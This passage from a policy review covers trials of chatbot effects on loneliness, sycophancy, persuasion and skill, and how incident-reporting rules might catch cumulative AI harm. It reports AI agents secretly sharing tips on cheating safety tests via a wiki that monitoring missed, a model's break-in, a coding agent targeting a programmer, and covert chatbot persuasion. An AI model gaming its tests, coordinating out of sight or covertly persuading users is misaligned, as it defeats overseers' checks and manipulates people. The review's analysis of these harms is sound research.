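The best-known trial is probably the one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The effects were tiny, with a regression coefficient for loneliness of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

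In a month-long trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people lonelier.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the opposite approach and removed people's access to AI. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, and its members met more people face to face. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Their mood and wider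 well-being did not measurably change.

The result is only suggestive, because participants knew how long they had gone without AI and those who managed two weeks earned $80 for it. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though correcting for this difference gave similar estimates.

Other trials found no effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the two groups ended up about equally lonely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot for a month and varied how much it behaved like a friend. Friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional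 or social health compared with colder ones.

### Flattery and real friends

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed a personal matter every other day with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group had no chatbot. Participants whose chatbot agreed with them rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with other people.

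*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier study, found a more worrying effect after much less exposure. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to repair it than people who used a less flattering one. Among those who only read a hypothetical chat, the difference was 28%. But in an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues on 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The results are compatible, since someone can accept part of the blame and still not want to apologise, but they make it harder to say how flattery affects a friendship over a year.

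### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the largest recent field trial of AI persuasion. The researchers built their own chatbot and let 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 SD compared with an ordinary chatbot. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change a participant's mind moved them by 0.36 SD.

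On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that means a shift in support of about 1 percentage point for the hidden version, compared with 21 for the other version. The hidden version was weak partly because conversations seldom offered a chance to deliver its message. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of users never encountered the message.

Open persuasion can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But the same ability could probably spread false beliefs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

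### Practice with and without help

Results differ more sharply among trials that measure skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away for the last three problems. In the second and better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others (0.20 SD). The whole session took about 15 minutes. The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. AI users also gave up more often in the first experiment, but the second did not clearly confirm this.

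By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more with AI. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on a test they then took without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) also found a benefit. People who had practised cancer diagnosis with AI were right in 87.7% of later cases without it, compared with 77.8% for people who had practised alone.

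How people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and the loss was concentrated among them. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 61% of AI users mostly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so more diligent people may have chosen to ask for explanations. The incentives also differed. The students earned more if they did well, whereas the people solving fractions received the same payment whatever they answered.

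In the longest of these trials, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied an AI mathematics tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years, randomly choosing which year groups received it. The tutor was part of a practice program and coached pupils instead of giving them answers. Pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what such software achieves without AI. Most pupils rarely asked the tutor for help, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of two years of heavy use.

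### How much of an effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues have the best evidence on persistence. In their main experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them gave a new rating. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

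More of the effect remains in shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up one month after people talked to GPT-4o about politics. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot praise social media, then asked participants about social media again three weeks later.

| Trial | What the AI changed | Time since the AI | Share of the effect left |
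|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Test scores without AI | One week | 54% |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | Attitudes to social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political attitudes | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | Five to ten months | 14% |

Loneliness did not follow this pattern. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' participants could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Only 442 people answered that survey, so the apparent growth in the effect may not be real. The 14-day group also reported still using AI less, which might have prolonged the benefit.

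### When repeated effects add up

An effect that fades can still build up if people are exposed again before it has gone. Suppose that each persuasive conversation moves a person's opinion by *e* points, and that a share *s* of the shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations the total settles at

e + es + es² + … = e / (1 − s)

With one conversation a month and 40% of the effect surviving each month, the total would settle at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would reach about five times. Frequency matters so much because, as in the simple model of damage and recovery, the total depends on the balance between harm and healing.

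The formula assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, but evidence from Velez and colleagues suggests otherwise. The third of their users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their opinions moved no further. Seven weekly surveys also found no clear upward trend. However, the persuasive messages were brief asides, and repeated long conversations might have a different effect.

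Fading may also stop before it is complete, leaving a small part of each shift permanent. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. If each conversation added a permanent 1.9 points, ten would add 19, and the total would keep growing until people reached the end of the scale. This is speculative, because the 1.9 points could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3, and nobody tested whether a second conversation adds as much as the first.

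Effects can also cancel across people. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so it would have influenced a national vote even less than it influenced individuals. If a company pushed everyone in one direction, the effects would not cancel in this way, though a rival's chatbot might push in the opposite direction. Cancelling is less reassuring for skills, because a student who learns more with AI does not help one who learns less, even if the average stays the same.

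People may resist as well. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 SD. This is a small example of the corrective reaction Jedlička expects from whole societies. But people are less likely to resist something they enjoy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

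The best evidence of compounding concerns people's preference for AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk with a human or an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience. Talking to AI made them more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. In the 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found that daily personal conversations with AI shifted preferences towards it and away from people.

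Kirk and colleagues also found that repetition mattered. After a month of regular conversations, people with a friendlier chatbot scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on interest in AI companionship than people with a colder one. In a companion study, a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. Users of the friendlier versions found them less engaging as the month went on but became sadder about the conversations ending. About 23% of all participants liked their chatbot less over time but wanted it more. These people might keep using a product they no longer enjoy.

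### Where trials and real use disagree

Trials often prompt conversations that people would not otherwise have. Anthropic's researchers found that severe distortion was rare in the Claude conversations they examined, and Velez and colleagues found that opportunities for political persuasion were also rare. Multiplying the effect of a paid persuasion experiment by a billion users would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

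Observational studies of AI companionship suggest more harm than experiments do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, about a year apart and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and unhappy people may seek out companions. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues avoided this self-selection, but it followed a cross-section of British adults for only a month. It may have been too short to detect the harm, or may have looked for it in the wrong people.

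Zhao and colleagues' results don't clearly support either view. Giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more among people who used it for longer each day, as we would expect if the effect simply grew with heavier use. It did help people more if they had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This would make sense if the effect built up over months or years, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

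The fraction trials make it more plausible that the Polish endoscopists did get worse at working without AI. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients seen before AI arrived differed from those seen after, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of growths found per colonoscopy did not significantly fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that brief trials alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Better evidence is hard to get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that datasets from real use have millions of observations but usually no measure of learning, while experiments measure learning in about a thousand people at most.

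None of these trials can measure what happens when a whole society changes. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial could ask coworkers for help because their coworkers were still used to being asked. If an entire office had relied on AI for ten years, one person who gave it up might find nobody to ask, so the trial could understate the long-term effect. The trial could also overstate the effect if people found new reasons to meet. Gradual disempowerment depends on society-wide changes like these, which researchers cannot test by randomly assigning countries to keep or replace their workers.

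Researchers could assign AI to whole schools or workplaces for several years, as Oreopoulos and Low did with year groups. But the product would keep changing. Their AI tutor began as an icon that pupils had to click, and the company made it open by default before the trial ended.

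## Whether incident reporting catches cumulative harm

Incident reports are likely to reveal an AI system that suddenly does serious damage but miss one that slightly harms millions of people for years. Governments are now deciding which AI incidents companies must report, and if officials hear only about sudden events, they will see those as the main danger. But requiring companies to report every small harm could bury the reports that need an urgent response.

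### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable under the EU AI Act, so the threshold is far lower than in the American definitions of catastrophe. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have 15 days to report an incident, or ten if someone has died.

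A low threshold doesn't help if nothing counts as an "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Under that description, a chatbot that keeps its users up too late but works as designed arguably never has an incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) also objects that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. Its example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Each program presumably did what its owner wanted, and higher prices are not on the Act's list of harms.

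The draft does cover some cumulative harm. Its examples of serious incidents include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people. One rejected application or one mistaken match could not establish either problem. For breaches of fundamental rights, the Commission wants companies to report only significant interference "on a large scale", so a company would have to examine many decisions together before it knew whether to report.

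California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to actual harm. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it arises from a single incident. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the law's only trigger that needs no confirmed harm is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls.

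The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the broadest definition of the three. It defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. This includes harm from ordinary use, harm from several systems at once, and harm to whole communities. The fuel-price example might well qualify. But the definition alone does not require companies to report anything, and the EU legislators left "series of events" out of their own definition.

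### The EU guidance is still a draft

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and had still not published the final version after the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* nominally applies from 2 August 2026, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little effect until those dates. The delay also gives the Commission time to add cumulative harm to the guidance.

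Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch consider that break-in reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

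### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

Another OpenAI incident from 2026 was much harder to classify. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, counts 15,000 edits and reports that two outside researchers found the activity by searching the open web.

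Hardly any of these posts would have been worth reporting alone, but together they were evidence that the agents were undermining the tests meant to show whether they were safe. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and as Constantin points out, the wiki fits neither category cleanly. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the Commission later confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but did not say when it arrived. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

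OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after the press reported it. It then agreed that more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), and promised a voluntary disclosure framework. The case only partly tests the rules on cumulative harm, because it is unclear whether the posts hurt anyone.

### A test with ten incidents

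Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance group Arcadia Impact, tested reporting criteria more systematically. They designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in health, finance, aviation and other fields. It has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
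2. Does the law exclude this area, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
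6. Does containing the harm require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible results are escalating the incident, alerting other countries, or discarding it. The researchers worked through ten documented incidents by hand and recorded which criterion decided each case. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

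| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage with Claude | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok's sexual images | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk, but below the threshold |
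| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets | Discard | Military use excluded |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Grouped, international and hard to reverse |
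| Pro-Kremlin websites that fed propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | Grouped, international and hard to reverse |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Grok's images and the psychological harm qualified only because criterion 4 let the researchers add up many small cases. They argue that rules that don't add up cases this way, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act, would systematically miss such harms.

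That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The five escalations out of ten cannot be treated as a detection rate, because the ten incidents were not a random sample and nobody outside the team had decided which of them deserved escalation. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because it did not include a large set of ordinary complaints that the framework should discard.

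The paper reports that the two cases that matter most here, Grok's images and the psychological harm, passed the severity test as groups. Yet each scored level 3 in several categories without reaching level 4 in any, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. The researchers seem to have relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe, which is reasonable, but a company with a reason not to report could judge differently.

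All ten incidents were already known, so the researchers tested whether a framework can classify known harm, which is easier than finding unknown harm. They recognise this problem, and say that a trigger is useless without both agreed definitions of harm and someone who has the data to apply them. For most types of AI incident, the developer holds nearly all the early data and has the least incentive to report it.

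### Harm that has no incident

Some harms do not divide into incidents that can be added up. Gomez and colleagues call these *standing conditions*, meaning ongoing, low-level harms across a large population, with no discrete start or end. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual decline of reliable information.

An event-based reporting rule fails when the harm is continuous. Chatbots distress users in many countries every week, so the test for international spread is always met. If that triggers an alarm, the alarm never stops and people learn to ignore it; otherwise, the authority never hears about the problem.

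Gomez and colleagues are a little too confident when they describe standing conditions as harm that has already occurred. Their first criterion requires AI to be among the causes, but their main example, OpenAI's estimate of users in distress, lacks a comparison group and so does not show that AI contributed to the distress. Figures like OpenAI's are better grounds for an investigation than for declaring an incident.

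### Grouping incidents by cause

Financial regulators have already dealt with a version of the accumulation problem. Under DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in the financial sector, firms must combine incidents with the same root cause when checking them against the law's thresholds. These include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. If the same software fault cost a bank €10,000 on each of 12 days, no single failure would reach the financial threshold, but the combined loss of €120,000 would.

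For AI, the method would go roughly like this:

1. The company records incidents even when they are too small to report.
2. It assigns each one a cause, which can be technical (such as a faulty update), a capability of the model, or something in the context of use.
3. It looks for earlier incidents with the same cause within a set period.
4. It assesses the severity of the whole group and reports the group if the total is high enough.

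This would settle the earlier example of 600 copies of an AI agent that each steal $2 million. If the copies share a flaw, their thefts form one group totaling $1.2 billion, whether or not a court would call them one incident.

The length of the counting period strongly affects which harms a company must report. Suppose it must report any group of 50 injuries that occur within 90 days. A flaw that injures 15 people a month would injure about 45 in that time, never reaching the threshold, although it would injure 180 a year. A longer period would catch it but would also group together more cases that are largely unrelated. Gomez and colleagues propose different periods for different types of cause.

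The definition of a shared cause matters just as much. A definition as broad as "the chatbot gave bad advice" would put almost every incident in one group, while one that required a particular line of code would group hardly any. Companies would also have to share data to find a cause that affects models from more than one of them, and even that might not be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues concede that perfect data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

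Grouping works best for harms like Grok's images, where each case is visible and the source is obvious. It would help much less with a model that contributed to a thousand scattered deaths a year, because nobody would have recorded most of those deaths as AI incidents.

### Watching for a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance monitoring for standing conditions, in which a company measures a harm continuously and reports an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. Financial firms do this with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed it.

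The proposal has three steps that must happen in order. Companies first need common categories, because OpenAI's signs of distress and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but do not measure the same thing. They then need to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. With those measurements, someone can set a baseline and decide what counts as abnormal, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise, or a rate above a fixed limit.

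An invented example shows why the baseline matters. A company checks 10 million users every week, and its software flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people, as seriously distressed. Chance alone would typically change that count by about √10,000, or 100, so the company sets its alarm to go off at a rise of 300. If a new model raises the rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the count rises by 1,000 and triggers the alarm immediately.

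Now suppose the rate instead rises by 0.5% of its current value each week, which is about 50 more people at first. If the company compares each week with the one before, the alarm will probably not go off all year, although by the end almost 13,000 people a week are showing signs of distress. If it compares each week with a fixed starting point, the alarm will go off after about six weeks. A rule meant to catch slow harm therefore needs a baseline that does not rise with the harm.

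Even a fixed baseline would miss harm that already existed at the start. If chatbots caused all 10,000 cases and the number stayed the same, nothing would count as abnormal. A regulator who had introduced this kind of monitoring for asbestos in 1960 might have accepted a high death rate as normal. The remedy is to limit the level of harm as well as any increase. The Bank of England, for example, requires firms to define the point at which a disruption to their services becomes intolerable.

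Such a limit would be hard to set for distress among chatbot users without a comparison group. Gomez and colleagues also warn that too few incidents have been recorded for reliable baselines. Developers have far more data in their users' conversations, but their results will not be comparable if each chooses its own baseline. The recorded rate may also jump when a company improves its detection software, even though its users are no worse off.

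### The missing denominator

Public databases of AI incidents cannot do this kind of monitoring, because they have no reliable way to turn counts into rates. The OECD's monitor searches the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifies them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Other databases rely on submissions from the public. Both kinds count the harms somebody noticed, but not the opportunities for harm.

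*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If a database lists 200 incidents one year and 400 the next, AI may have become more dangerous, or journalists may have become more interested. If people also used AI three times as much in the second year, recorded incidents per use fell by a third.

Self-driving cars are unusual in that regulators know both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. In hiring, almost all of the 500 largest American companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences. In medicine, it isn't clear what to count. Suppose a hospital records 20 bad outcomes in a month in which its AI produced 100,000 outputs, doctors responded to 4,000 of its recommendations, and 1,000 patients had some contact with it. The rate is 0.02% of outputs,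 0.5% of recommendations that doctors responded to, or 2% of patients. None of these rates would show whether AI caused the outcomes.

News coverage probably also skews the count towards sudden events. The first breakdown of a chatbot user is news, but the five-hundredth may not be. When a profession's skills decline slowly, there is no obvious day for a newspaper to report it. The large share of sudden events in an incident database is therefore weak evidence that AI harm is mostly sudden.

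Individual reports can still reveal a wider pattern if someone knows who uses the system. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht, *From individual experience to collective evidence*, which proposes a framework for identifying systemic harm from such reports. One way is to compare each group's share of complaints with its share of users. If pensioners are 10% of a benefits chatbot's users but send 30% of the complaints, their complaint rate is almost four times everyone else's. Unless pensioners complain more readily, the chatbot is probably serving them worse. This comparison would miss harm that affected all groups equally or that its victims did not notice.

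Catching cumulative harm also requires somewhere for people to send complaints. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the Commission's draft for offering no structured way for users, researchers or civil society groups to report. Of the nine American industries that Wei and Heim examined, pesticides are perhaps the closest match to diffuse harm from AI, because they can affect both farm workers and distant consumers. Information about pesticide harm comes from workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and many government agencies. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the authorities. But a pilot usually knows when a bird has hit the plane, while someone whose judgement a chatbot has slowly distorted may not know there is anything to report.

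### Whether more reports would hide emergencies

Officials have a good reason not to collect everything. In its draft guidance, the European Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to keep authorities from receiving information that requires no action. If companies sent a report on each of half a million distressed users every week, and each took an official ten minutes to read, the authority would need more than 2,000 full-time staff for the reading alone. Many of the reports would be false alarms, and a warning that a model had helped someone make a nerve agent could go unread among them for days.

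This is a strong argument against individual reports of minor harm, but a much weaker one against grouping or tolerance monitoring. Grouping turns hundreds of related cases into one report, and tolerance monitoring might require only a few numbers a week from each company. Slow harm could also have its own channel, so that it never competes with emergencies. Wei and Heim also suggest, for a different reason, that governments may need separate schemes, one to help an industry learn from its mistakes and another to hold companies responsible. They found that schemes rarely succeed at both, because companies are less willing to volunteer information that may lead to a fine.

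The EU currently seems to have too little information. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The July amendment may help, because it gives the AI Office a larger role in supervision and in receiving serious-incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A central office is more likely to notice that small incidents in several countries share a cause.

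Tolerance monitoring could still overwhelm an authority with false alarms if companies measured too many things. A company that tracked 50 types of harm in 30 countries would make 78,000 weekly comparisons a year. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, as in the example above, chance alone would set off about 105 alarms a year at that one company. The authority could avoid most of them by waiting until a rise had lasted four weeks. That would be far too slow for a stolen model, but the delay would matter little for a harm that had been building up for years.

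## How laws made for slow harm work and how well

Laws on slow harm have worked best when they limited everyone's exposure, and worst when officials first had to prove who had harmed whom. Limits on chemicals, the monitoring of medicines, rules for banks and the EU's rules for online platforms all deal with harm that no single incident reveals. These laws have also failed in ways that an AI law could easily repeat.

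### Limits on chemical exposure

Wet cement can contain chromate, which gives some construction workers a lasting skin allergy after repeated contact. In 1983 Swedish producers began adding a compound that reduces how much chromate dissolves in water, and in 1989 Sweden limited this soluble chromate to two parts per million. The EU applied the same limit from 2005. *Prevalence of contact allergy to metals in the European general population* found chromium allergy in 0.2% of Swedes and 1.7% of Portuguese men, and suggests that Portugal's late limit may explain the men's high rate. But 1.0% of Portuguese women were also allergic, and presumably few of them handled cement, so chromium in leather shoes may account for much of the gap between the two countries.

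The trend among German construction workers is better evidence. *Occupational contact allergy in bricklayers, tile setters etc* reports that chromate allergy did not decline before 2000 but kept falling in later years. It attributes the fall mainly to low-chromate cement. *Epidemiological Comparative Study on Contact Sensitisations in Woodworkers With Occupational Dermatitis* also reports a substantial fall among construction workers over 20 years.

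The EU limit reduced exposure from every cement producer at once, so nobody had to work out which bag had harmed which bricklayer. But it came 22 years after Swedish producers started using the remedy.

Most EU-wide limits on chemicals now come from REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The trigger, according to *Restrictions process* (2007), the relevant chapter of the law, is an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment that requires action across the EU. Officials must also consider the economic and social effects, including whether alternatives exist. The procedure has four steps:

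1. A national government, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) at the Commission's request, announces a proposal and has a year to submit the evidence.
2. Two ECHA committees assess the risks and the economic effects within another year.
3. The Commission drafts the restriction within three months.
4. National experts vote on it, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object.

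The restriction process should take 30 months at most, according to *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), published by two environmental campaign groups. In the years before 2020 it took 67 months on average. The report also examined 22 restrictions that the Commission had planned in 2022. By April 2026 only six had become law and 14 were effectively frozen. The Commission had never met its three-month deadline, and its delays averaged two years.

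The Commission reported a more favourable count of 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The campaigners left out seven restrictions that were already well advanced in 2022, which may explain much of the difference. ECHA has pointed to other weaknesses, including poor data, out-of-date registrations and its committees' workload, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*.

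Restrictions do seem to be worth their cost once they are adopted. ECHA's *Restricting hazardous chemicals protects millions of Europeans from serious diseases* (2021) puts their health benefits at about €2.1 billion a year. Chemistry World reports associated costs of €500 million a year, but a cost of €1.7 billion for all the restrictions proposed from 2010 to 2020. The smaller figure apparently covers only the restrictions whose health benefits ECHA could estimate in money. The estimates in ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* come from the files prepared for each restriction, so they are largely forecasts.

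### Side effects that appear after approval

Medicines regulators assume that trials before approval will miss some harms. A trial of 3,000 people will probably not reveal a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. EU law therefore requires companies to report suspected serious reactions within 15 days and to reassess each medicine's benefits and risks periodically. A committee of the European Medicines Agency examines the evidence, and regulators can change the instructions, restrict the medicine's use or take it off the market.

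The trigger is a *signal*, a pattern that deserves investigation. One common way to find a signal is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction) / (share of reports about other drugs that mention it)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is 2% / 0.5% = 4. Analysts often investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. They do not need to know how many people took the drug, so the method partly avoids the missing denominator that makes AI incident databases hard to interpret.

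This kind of monitoring worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that American regulators licensed in August 1998. By the following July, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel that is rare in infants. Health officials recommended suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

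It worked badly for Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people in pain, so few doctors had reason to suspect the drug. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on another painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no group taking neither drug, so it could not show whether Merck was right. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 among 1,299 on the placebo. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

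Harm from chatbots would probably resemble Vioxx more than RotaShield, because loneliness, depression and bad decisions are common without AI. Reporting ratios could show that one chatbot receives an unusual share of complaints about self-harm, but they would not reveal damage that every chatbot did equally.

### Buffers and stress tests for banks

Bank regulators address systemic harm partly by requiring banks to hold capital that can absorb losses, whatever causes them. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors lost any. Under the international Basel III rules, national authorities can require extra capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast. This *countercyclical buffer* addresses risk that builds up slowly, even though each loan may be sensible.

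The standard guide compares total lending, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-term trend. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the suggested buffer is

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

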